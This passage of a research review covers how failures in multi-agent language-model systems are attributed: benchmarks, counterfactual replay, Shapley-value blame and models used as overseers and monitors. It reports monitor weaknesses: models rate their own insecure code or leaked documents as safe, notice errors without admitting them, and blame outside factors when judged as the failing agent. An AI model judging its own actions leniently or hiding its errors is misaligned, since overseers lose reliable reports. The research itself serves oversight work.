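Some of the difficulty arises because transcripts like Who&When's record what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In the refund run, such a record might not show which policy the payer was given, so nobody could tell whether the payer or the retriever made the mistake. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the benchmark's failures for this reason. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs that includes the agents' full inputs. Judges given only the outputs and basic labels identified the right step in 16 or 17 percent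 of these runs, depending on the method. With the full record, they identified it in 28 to 30 percent.

Both definitions of the decisive step concern what would have happened otherwise, so all of these judges face a counterfactual question. They answer it from the text, without executing anything. Even in the stage that Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, a language model only considers whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. They state that this is an assessment by a model and not a replay. *Who Broke the System?*, which also defines the decisive step counterfactually, says that its judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory".

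A judge's score on Who&When therefore measures agreement with people who also reasoned from transcripts. If the judge and the annotators disagree about whether another search would have saved the refund run, the benchmark counts the judge as wrong even though no one tried another search. Annotators sometimes disagree with one another too. For TraceElephant, annotators' independent first choices of step had a reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

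Chen and colleagues also let one judge rerun the system from a suspected step and see what changed. This raised its accuracy at identifying the decisive step from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, a gain of about seven runs out of 220. The gain may be small because the judge had already worked out most of the useful counterfactuals from the text. It could also be that the annotators' labels don't closely follow what a rerun would show, or that a short rerun provides little information.

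### Failures made to order

Researchers can avoid relying on anyone's judgment to identify the decisive error by causing the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When released in 2026, starts from runs that succeeded. Its pipeline replays a run up to some step, injects an error there and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. It produced 12,326 failed runs in which the error that caused the failure is known.

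The injected error is, almost by construction, the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, since everything before it comes from a successful run and the original action led to success. It need not be the point of no return, because a later agent may have had a chance to catch it. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so a few of these runs might have failed after that step even without the injected error.

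The bigger problem is that an injected error can look different from a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step from that step's words alone. On 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, it picked the injected error every time. On 3,276 runs of a second agent, it did so 95 percent of the time using only the agent's written reasoning. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole transcript, found 59 percent of the errors in the text games. Because the classifier can't compare a step with those before or after it, a perfect score on these runs isn't evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

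The text-game runs contain an even cruder clue to where the error is. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error, because of how the pipeline resumes the run. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7 percent. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was, one model lost about 98 points and the other between 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. So untrained judges seem to look for the mistake itself, while training on the labels can teach a model to rely on traces of how researchers made the failures.

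Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural ones. A classifier that reads one turn at a time found 66 percent of the injected errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the injected errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3 percent overall. The types of task also differed between the injected and natural errors, which may explain part of the contrast, but we can't tell from an overall score which judge would be more useful on real failures.

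### Always naming the last step

A method can score highly at finding the decisive error by using only a step's position in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. A run succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state, which allows an exact test for the point of no return. After each change an agent makes to the database, a program checks whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first change after which they can't.

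Only 66 of 596 failed runs, or 11 percent, had such a step. In nearly all the others, the agent had stopped too early, often by handing the customer over to a human, and the task could still have been finished. By convention, the researchers labeled these runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On three sets of runs with many of these early stops, a rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

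A GPT-4o judge scored lower than this rule on all three sets, largely because it tended to name an early root cause instead of the late point where the agent gave up. This is partly a difference in definitions. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 percent. Many of its earlier errors apparently came from using a different definition, not from misreading the runs.

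The proportion of failures with a decisive step that replay can confirm depends on the agent as well as the task. On the same airline tasks, it ranged from 35 percent for a small Llama model to zero for a Mistral model. For GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks, it was 87 percent. So omissions don't always account for most failures, and a benchmark should report this proportion.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method improves on position alone:

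positional lift = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best positional rule

The positional rules always name the first, middle or last step. The researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half, to avoid favouring whichever rule happens to fit the data. A method that ignores the content of a run should have a lift of about zero.

The best rule that ignores a run's contents is to always name the first step on the shorter Who&When runs, which is right 15.9 percent of the time, and the last step on the longer ones, which is right about 12 percent of the time. The original study's best score on the longer runs was 8.8 percent, below that baseline. Subtracting these baselines from more recent results gives the following lifts, in percentage points.

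| Method | Shorter runs: accuracy | Lift | Longer runs: accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 45.2 | 29 | Not tested | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tested by Qi and colleagues | 46.8 | 31 | 27.6 | 16 |
| Qi and colleagues' own method | 48.4 | 33 | 22.4 | 10 |
| Liao and colleagues' method, using GPT-4o | 50.0 | 34 | 32.8 | 21 |

These gains are far too large for position to explain. Naagarajan and Streif likewise found that several published systems beat the best positional rule on Who&When, one of them by a factor of 3.2. The methods they ran themselves did much worse. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 6 of 30 pairings of a method with a baseline showed a reliable gain, and all six involved judges looking for the first wrong step in a maths solution, not in an agent's run.

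A large lift shows that a judge uses the content of a transcript. It doesn't show that the judge considers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because some mistakes are obvious from the step itself.

### Redrawing a step and running the agents again

A developer can test the counterfactual by replaying the run. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, lets the developer force a different action, change a tool's result, edit what the agent has read so far or swap in another model. The basic intervention, as described earlier, is to resample the suspect step many times from the same model. If the run then usually succeeds, the original choice mattered.

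The complication is that every later step gets redrawn too. We can see the effect by using the made-up chances from the refund example, and assuming that nothing else goes wrong once the retriever finds the current policy. Redrawing the checker's step rescues the run 60 percent of the time. Redrawing the payer's step rescues it 64 percent of the time, because the payer stops in one case out of ten and a redrawn checker catches six-tenths of the rest:

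0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

The payer now looks slightly more important than the checker, although nearly all of its effect comes from giving the checker a second chance. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. In the refund run, that step is the checker's approval, which is also the point of no return. One weakness of this rule is that the chosen step can depend on how many replays the developer runs. With enough replays, the rule could pick a late step that rescues only one run in fifty, because even that effect becomes detectable.

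Some failures also need two errors, so no single step can account for them. For these, Shah divides responsibility among the steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages how much holding each step at what actually happened adds to the chance of failure, across every order in which the steps could be held.

Shah tested this on an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when resampled. If neither error is held in place, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one error in place raises it to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Each error therefore adds 0.21 if it is held first and 0.7 if it is held second, which averages 0.455. The estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and close to zero for a step that didn't affect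 the outcome.

The refund run is more complicated because the payer's action depends on what the retriever finds. The table applies the method to the made-up chances. In the last column, we hold fixed the payer's habit of following whatever policy it reads, rather than the sum it entered.

| Agent | Chance of rescue after redrawing this step and all later ones | Shapley value, fixing the acts | Shapley value, fixing the payer's habit |
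|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Payer | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Checker | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Both sets of Shapley values add up to 0.96, so unlike the chances of rescue, they can serve as shares of the failure. But they rank the agents very differently. If we hold the payer's act fixed, it enters 200 dollars even when the retriever finds the current policy, so a better search can't help. If we hold only its habit fixed, a better search leads to the right refund. Shah warns against blaming a step that merely carries out an earlier decision, but Shah's version, which holds acts fixed, puts some blame on such steps when one step depends on another. This didn't matter in the artificial test because the two steps there could go wrong independently.

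### Rescuing a run and explaining its failure

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test for each step. A language model that knows the run failed proposes three small corrections to the step. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if any of them leads to success, and 0 otherwise. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 percent.

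Most of these repairs are less certain than the word "replay" suggests. On the programming benchmark, the researchers ran the corrected code. On the other three, which covered maths problems, web searches and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. For those repairs, 354 of the 555, the method still relies on a model's guess about what would have happened, much as a judge that reads a transcript does.

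The score also depends on how many corrections one tries. If each proposal has a chance p of rescuing the run, the chance that at least one of K proposals does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With the payer's chance of 0.1 per proposal, three proposals would give it a score of 1 about 27 percent of the time, and thirty would do so about 96 percent of the time. The payer would be no more responsible in the second case, because the only difference is how many ways to save the run someone tried.

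More fundamentally, changing a step can save a run even if that step didn't contribute to the failure. Suppose a fourth agent in the refund run had greeted the customer before the payer acted. If we replaced its greeting with a message stating the current policy, the payer might enter the right sum. The greeting would then score 1, although nothing was wrong with it and almost any other greeting would have led to the same loss. Bonagiri and colleagues partly guard against this by preferring small edits and having other models review the attributions. But the score shows only that some replacement would have worked, whereas people judging responsibility seem to care about which replacements were likely.

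A method can repair failures without diagnosing them. In CausalFlow's own comparison on programming tasks, rewriting the whole answer repaired 80 percent of failures, compared with 41 percent for CausalFlow. Rewriting is clearly better for a developer who only needs working code, but it doesn't identify which step went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026) explicitly makes the same distinction between repair and diagnosis. It scores judges by whether their proposed change works when replayed, and credits an effective intervention even if it isn't the earliest cause.

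### Restoring the state of a run

A replay is informative only if it starts from the situation the agents were actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure whether it does instead of assuming so. They propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something earlier in its run should support the claim with a replay that changes only that thing. They also call for a published replay certificate, the measured rate at which unaltered restored runs behave like the original. They review existing replay methods, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, and find none that reports this rate.

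Restoring a saved state can go wrong unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued from it using fixed rules in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, even when they differed from the original run. They differed from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

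The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but they left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. All five copies restarted the sequence at the same wrong place, so they matched one another but not the original. Once the researchers also saved the position, every restored run matched the original.

A developer who wants to know what would have happened in a particular run, with the same tool failures, needs a replay with the same random numbers as the original. Shah's method compares the spread of outcomes over many replays, so it can tolerate different random numbers as long as they vary from one replay to the next. If five replays shared the same sequence, the method would count one result five times.

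The experiment doesn't show that such errors have changed any published attribution. The rules called for a retry when a tool failed, so the final result was the same as in the original run in all 24 states. A language model might respond to an unexpected tool failure by giving up or taking another route, and nobody has measured how often that would change which step looks decisive. Exact replay may not be possible for models that run on a provider's servers because, as Shah notes, their answers can vary even at the settings meant to make them repeatable.

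## Models as overseers of other agents

Replaying a run takes time and isn't always possible, so it is tempting to let a language model read the transcript, or watch the agent at work, and say what went wrong. The box-lifting results give a reason to worry about this, which can be put as an argument:

1. An overseer has to find what would have prevented a failure.
2. What would have prevented a failure is a fact about what would have happened otherwise.
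3. Language models judge agents more by what they did than by what they could have done.
4. So where the agent that did the most isn't the one that could have changed the outcome, a language model will blame the wrong agent.

In the refund run, a judge that relies on visible contributions will probably blame the payer. A developer who trusted the verdict would rewrite the payer's instructions, but the shop's files would still contain an outdated policy and the checker would still skip its checks.

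### Weak points in the argument

Blame can be used to assign liability as well as to prevent the next failure. If three companies supplied the shop's three agents, the shop may mainly want to know who owes it 100 dollars, and that depends on contracts and duties. Liability can also change while the counterfactuals stay the same. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divided fault before and after the researchers removed the AI system from the parties who could bear it. Removing the AI doesn't change what would have prevented the harm, but jurors have to reassign its share of the fault to the remaining parties. The study links this to what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", the excessive responsibility that people place on the nearest human operator.

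Blame can also deter carelessness. An employer may discipline a careless checker to keep other checkers careful, even if a proper check would have missed the error. Software agents presumably don't fear a reprimand, but a developer who penalises skipped checks during training should get fewer of them. To do this, the developer needs to know which agent neglected its duty, but not whether the neglect affected the outcome.

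An overseer that debugs runs or steps in to stop them does need to work out what would have happened otherwise, so for this kind of oversight the argument depends on how language models judge. There is little evidence on this. Xiang and colleagues found that models based their judgments on force, while people considered both actual and possible effort, but those models date from 2024 or earlier and gave immediate ratings of people lifting boxes.

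It is also unclear how the result would apply to software. A contestant could have pulled harder, but "effort" has no obvious meaning for an agent that looks up policies. It could mean the number of steps the agent takes, or how much it reasons before acting, which developers can adjust in many models. But a payer that reasoned for longer might still follow the outdated policy, while a retriever that ran one more quick search might have found the current one. We can probably better describe what an agent "could have done" by running it again and recording the range of things it does.

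Training overseers to blame as people do would not be a safe remedy, because they would also learn people's errors, such as hindsight bias. People's judgments of machines also vary with the situation in which machines and humans are compared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. An overseer trained on such judgments might learn to judge machines leniently or harshly, depending on the examples.

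### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

To test more directly whether models miss the act that would have prevented a failure, we can ask them to name it and then replay the run to check their answer. *ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, does this with 13 recent models and is the best evidence so far.

Its runs take place in a simulated back office of an online retailer. A worker, an agent built on a small language model, handles tasks such as compensating a customer for late deliveries. The worker has to find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds, leave out promotional orders and avoid confusing the customer with another of the same name. A program then compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

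When a worker fails, a second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run. It is told that the run failed but not why. It must choose one step and one action to replace it. The software restores the records to their state just before that step, executes the new action, and lets the same worker continue alone. The diagnoser can't pass advice to the worker because the software discards or shortens free text.

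The score is called causal repair:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

Each rate comes from five continuations. The second rate comes from a placebo, in which the software restores the run at the same step and repeats the worker's original action. Workers behave somewhat randomly, so some runs succeed on a second try without any correction. When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the workers succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. A diagnoser could be credited with those successes if there were no placebo for comparison. With the placebo, repeating the original action at random steps scores −0.6 points, which is zero apart from sampling noise.

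The researchers used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. They kept a run only if the worker had failed the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom recovered when restarted from the run's first irreversible action. The environment is deterministic, and the software checks that each restored step reproduces its original result, so the kind of faulty restoration that Pakhomov and Nijkamp found is less of a concern.

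Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. Five of the failures went unrepaired in every continuation from every model. Picking the best of the 13 proposals for each failure would give the workers a success rate of 72.3 percent.

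Current models can therefore often find a correction that works, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the argument. So do some of the details. A diagnoser that attended mainly to what the worker did should struggle with failures where the worker left something undone. The table groups a selection of failures by what was wrong at the end and shows causal repair averaged over the 13 models.

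| What was wrong at the end | Failures | Average causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| A refund and an email were missing or incomplete | 12 | +73.5 |
| A refund was missing | 3 | +71.3 |
| A refund had the wrong amount | 6 | +40.3 |
| The worker made a refund it shouldn't have | 6 | +31.5 |
| Three or more kinds of error | 13 | +13.4 |

The models did best on the omissions. Similarly, among the 33 failures from tasks with information in images, they repaired more of those in which the worker had never opened an image (+50.2) than of those in which it had (+27.6). This is surely partly because a single action can supply a missing step but can't take back a refund. Still, these models clearly don't overlook what an agent failed to do.

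However, the experiment only partly tests the argument's conclusion. The prompt asks for a replacement action, so a diagnoser has to generate an alternative even if it would not do so when asked only who was at fault. Each run also has only one worker, so there is no other agent to blame by mistake.

### Thirteen diagnoses of one failed run

The models disagreed most about a 44-step run in which a worker paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, emailed the customer and finished. The checking program recorded one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

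| Replacement action | Diagnosers | Successes after it | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email (step 43) | Seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a better email (step 43) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order (step 34) | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
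| Look up a different order (step 34) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the last refund (step 42) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash raised a refund from 2.66 euros to 12.26. The email was the only recorded fault, so the original refund was apparently right, and Gemini's change introduced an error that the worker couldn't undo. If Gemini had left the refund alone and the worker had written its email again, the run would have succeeded three times in five. A judge that only reads the transcript could have found the diagnosis plausible, as Gemini presumably did.

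A benchmark that accepted only step 43 as correct would count Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as wrong on this run, although looking up the order at step 34 worked as well by this measure as two of the emails did. But each continuation is worth 20 points, so the gap between +80 and +60 could easily be luck.

The researchers scored each model by how often it chose the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, 87 percent of the time, but ranked eighth on causal repair. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked eleventh on agreement and fourth on repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43.

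That figure probably understates the connection, because the repair ranking is unreliable. When the researchers split the 62 failures in half at random and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.47 on average, which implies a reliability of about 0.62 for the full set. Even a perfect measure of a model's ability to repair failures would correlate with the observed ranking at only about √0.62, or 0.79. Individual diagnoses also scored higher when they matched the most popular step, averaging +48.1 compared with +30.5 for the others. But this agreement is among models, and nobody has compared repair with agreement between models and human annotators on these runs.

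A step's position explains little of the models' success in identifying which step was at fault. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower when the researchers made it choose the last step every time, although that strategy does well on some benchmarks with fixed answers.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* also tests live supervisors, because a diagnosis after the fact comes too late for the customer. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the software shows the supervisor the run so far and the action the worker is about to take. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it, but can make only one replacement per run. It isn't told whether the run will fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that succeeded, and subtracted 5 points for every intervention.

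The table compares the five supervisors. The "after the fact" column gives their causal repair when diagnosing the same 62 failures, and the net score covers all 87 runs.

| Supervisor | After the fact | Live, on failing runs | False alarms on 25 good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
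| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and in few of the successful ones. Because the failures all came from three weaker workers and most of the successes from a stronger one, the supervisors could have done this by recognising the workers. To check, the researchers added successful runs by the weaker workers. The supervisors raised false alarms in 8 percent of cases where a weaker worker succeeded and 18 percent where the stronger one did, whereas recognising the workers would have led to more false alarms for the weaker ones.

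The supervisors mostly detected when a run needed help, but differed in how much they helped. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from +45.2 as a diagnoser to +30.6 as a supervisor, a significant drop. It tended to intervene early and make the worker read something. Interventions of this kind made up 81 percent of its total on failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other four supervisors. In 40 percent of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later named when diagnosing the same run. A worker that has read the right document can still make the same mistake, and by then Sol had used its only intervention.

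To choose well, a supervisor has to predict what the worker will do with the new information, which means simulating another agent. Sol seems to have been too optimistic about what the worker would do. It also wrote the least at each decision, about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the two leading supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700. More thought might have helped, but the experiment didn't vary how much the supervisors thought.

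The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the run failed, because a diagnoser also sees every later step, including the mistake itself. Of the four models tested in both roles, only Sol did significantly worse as a live supervisor, so we can't say that explaining failures and preventing them are generally different skills. But someone choosing a supervisor by diagnosis scores could have picked Sol, even though a small open-weight model would have done better.

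False alarms did almost no harm in this back office, because the workers usually finished the task anyway. They would matter more where most runs go well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and a supervisor intervenes at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates, which were 59 of 62 failing runs and 2 of 25 good ones. It would intervene in about 48 of the failing runs and 76 of the 950 good ones, so most of its interventions would be unnecessary. The test had only 25 good runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower.

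These results have other limitations. All the runs come from one simulated business, and one small worker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers made 210 attempts to collect failures from a stronger worker but found none that met their criteria, so we don't know whether more capable agents' mistakes are harder to repair. The workers' mistakes were also unintentional, and an agent that meant to do harm might respond differently to a correction.

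The models also differed in reasoning effort. The Claude models ran below maximum effort because, at maximum, their reasoning could use up the entire output allowance before they answered. With a larger allowance and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points between medium and maximum effort, which could be due to chance.

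### When the judge wrote the error itself

An overseer is often a copy of the agent it oversees, or the same model later in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the overseer's judgment. They had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails, and varied only how the action was presented. In one format, the user submitted the action in a fresh conversation. In another, the action was in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

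Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, a model that had written insecure code because of hidden instructions was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

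Telling the model who had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The bias came from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Developers who test a monitor on stored examples from other sources can therefore overestimate how well it judges its own actions. Khullar and colleagues report that a monitor judging whether code was correct scored 0.99 on such examples, where 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.89 or 0.92, depending on the format, when the monitor judged its own code. More reasoning didn't consistently help. The ten models tested are now old. A simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict.

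A related experiment suggests that models sometimes notice their own errors without reporting them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. They then repeated the same words in a message labeled as coming from a user, a tool or the system's memory. In 10 of 12 settings, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but it did so 87 percent of the time when the same arithmetic was labeled as a memory.

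Part of this effect is unrelated to authorship, because repeating a claim separately draws attention to it. In a follow-up with one model, setting the claim apart accounted for some of the gain by itself. Each setting also had only 30 problems. The models often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong claim, so an agent's failure to admit a mistake is weak evidence that it didn't detect one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar blind spot in most of the models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.

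What a model blames for a failure can also depend on its role. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to help write 200 failure scenarios, each of which could be due to the agent or to something outside it, such as vague instructions. They asked models for the cause twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. In the 100 scenarios involving two agents, GPT-5.1 changed its answer with its role 26 times. In 23 of those cases, it blamed outside factors as the agent but blamed the agent as the auditor. People show the same asymmetry, for instance when they put their own lateness down to traffic and a colleague's down to laziness.

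When the other party was a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 failures and changed its answer in the other six. This may reflect deference to people, but GPT-5.1 also wrote the scenarios and may have made the agents' mistakes more obvious than it was supposed to. Because the failures have no right answer, the test can only show whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

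Li and colleagues therefore also built failures with a known cause. The cause was external if the agent lacked necessary information, and internal if it had the information but still answered wrongly. On financial questions, Qwen3-30B identified the cause 53 percent of the time when asked in both roles. A much smaller model, trained to argue from both roles before reaching one conclusion, was right 71 percent of the time and changed its answer less often.

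Agents that appear to excuse themselves may instead be misled by their position in a process. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents handled a product in turn and reported any defect they noticed. When a different company ran each agent, those built on GPT-4.1 Mini identified the source of a defect 37 percent of the time if it was another company but only 6 percent of the time if it was their own. But the agent at the step where a defect enters finds it in its incoming paperwork, so it naturally blames an earlier step. Accuracy depended on position in the same way when one company ran the whole chain and no agent had a rival to blame.

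Agents may also be less self-serving than people when they assign blame. In the foraging game described earlier, Okada and colleagues found that people claimed more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents.

Less research has tested whether a model acting as a judge favours people over machines. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) labelled one of two stories as written by a person and the other as written by a language model. Swapping the labels changed how often the judge chose the first story, by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models favoured the story labelled as human. They were judging quality, though, and a judge that prefers stories labelled as human isn't necessarily more lenient about human mistakes.

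Newer models may have less of this bias when told who wrote something. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings of a transcript by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. But telling models who wrote something also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, so the small difference in ratings doesn't show that the newer models judge their own preceding turn fairly.

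### When other agents have already named a culprit

Arslan's main result concerns the auditor, a separate model that reads the six agents' reports and decides where the defect entered. A report could include the line "Suspected origin: step 1" along with what the agent had observed. In 59 percent of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, no agent named the true origin. In those runs, the auditor found it only 4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five possible steps. The same auditor was right 60 percent of the time when given the original paperwork instead of the reports.

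Deleting only the line about the suspected origin raised the auditor's accuracy in these cases from 4 to 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 14 to 53 percent on a smaller sample, and GPT-5 from 5 to 28 percent. The auditors had been repeating the agents' accusation even though the reports contained enough other evidence to do better.

Deleting the line has a cost, because the agents are sometimes right. When one of them had named the true origin, the deletion lowered the original auditor's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, compared with a gain of 41.2 when none had. If w is the share of cases in which no agent names the true origin, deletion helps overall when

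41.2 × w > 14.7 × (1 − w)

which holds when w is more than about 0.26. Agents that are right three times in four are close to the point where their accusations do as much good as harm. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, the deletion had no detectable cost, so the threshold will differ from one system to another.

In the refund run, the checker, the only witness, might report that the payer entered the wrong sum. An auditor that repeated this report would direct the developer to the wrong agent.

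### Using a model as a judge or overseer

An operator can start by asking the judge to describe an alternative before it assigns blame. In the refund run, the judge would have to say which act it would replace, what it would put in its place, and how likely the agent was to act that way if run again. A judge inclined to blame the payer would then have to notice that another payer would probably have entered the same sum. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Models in *ReplayRCA* often found a working correction when prompted for one, but no study seems to have compared verdicts of blame with and without this step. The judge could also write down an alternative and then ignore it when it reaches a verdict.

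Replay can test the alternative and should include the placebo. Testing each proposal this way takes about ten continuations, which is practical for small agents but requires a lot of compute for large ones. Trying several proposals is worthwhile because a model's diagnosis of a single run isn't very stable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74 percent of them.

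When operators can't replay a run, they should be wary of patterns they find in transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a collection of runs in which malicious text had led agents to act unsafely. In 84.9 percent of those runs, the text had arrived through an online service rather than a local file. But 84.6 percent of all the tasks delivered the text that way, so the first figure is not evidence that online services made unsafe actions more likely.

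Knowing that a run failed, and how, helps a judge find a repair. But the judge shouldn't know the outcome when deciding whether an agent should have seen the failure coming. A live overseer never knows how the run will end, so a test that reveals the ending can overrate the overseer, as the diagnosis scores did for GPT-6.1 Sol. A test of a live overseer should also include successful runs, ideally in the proportion the operator expects in practice.

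The judge should work in a new conversation, particularly if it is the same model as the agent. Agents' reports should keep observations separate from accusations, so that the operator can withhold the accusations when they are often wrong. The operator can estimate how often accusations are wrong from past failures whose cause is known.

An operator choosing between judges should compare how often their corrections work, rather than how often they agree with one another or with an annotator. *ReplayRCA* estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337. If the purpose is to settle liability or enforce a duty, the success rate of corrections is the wrong measure, because a checker can neglect its job in a run that no check would have saved.
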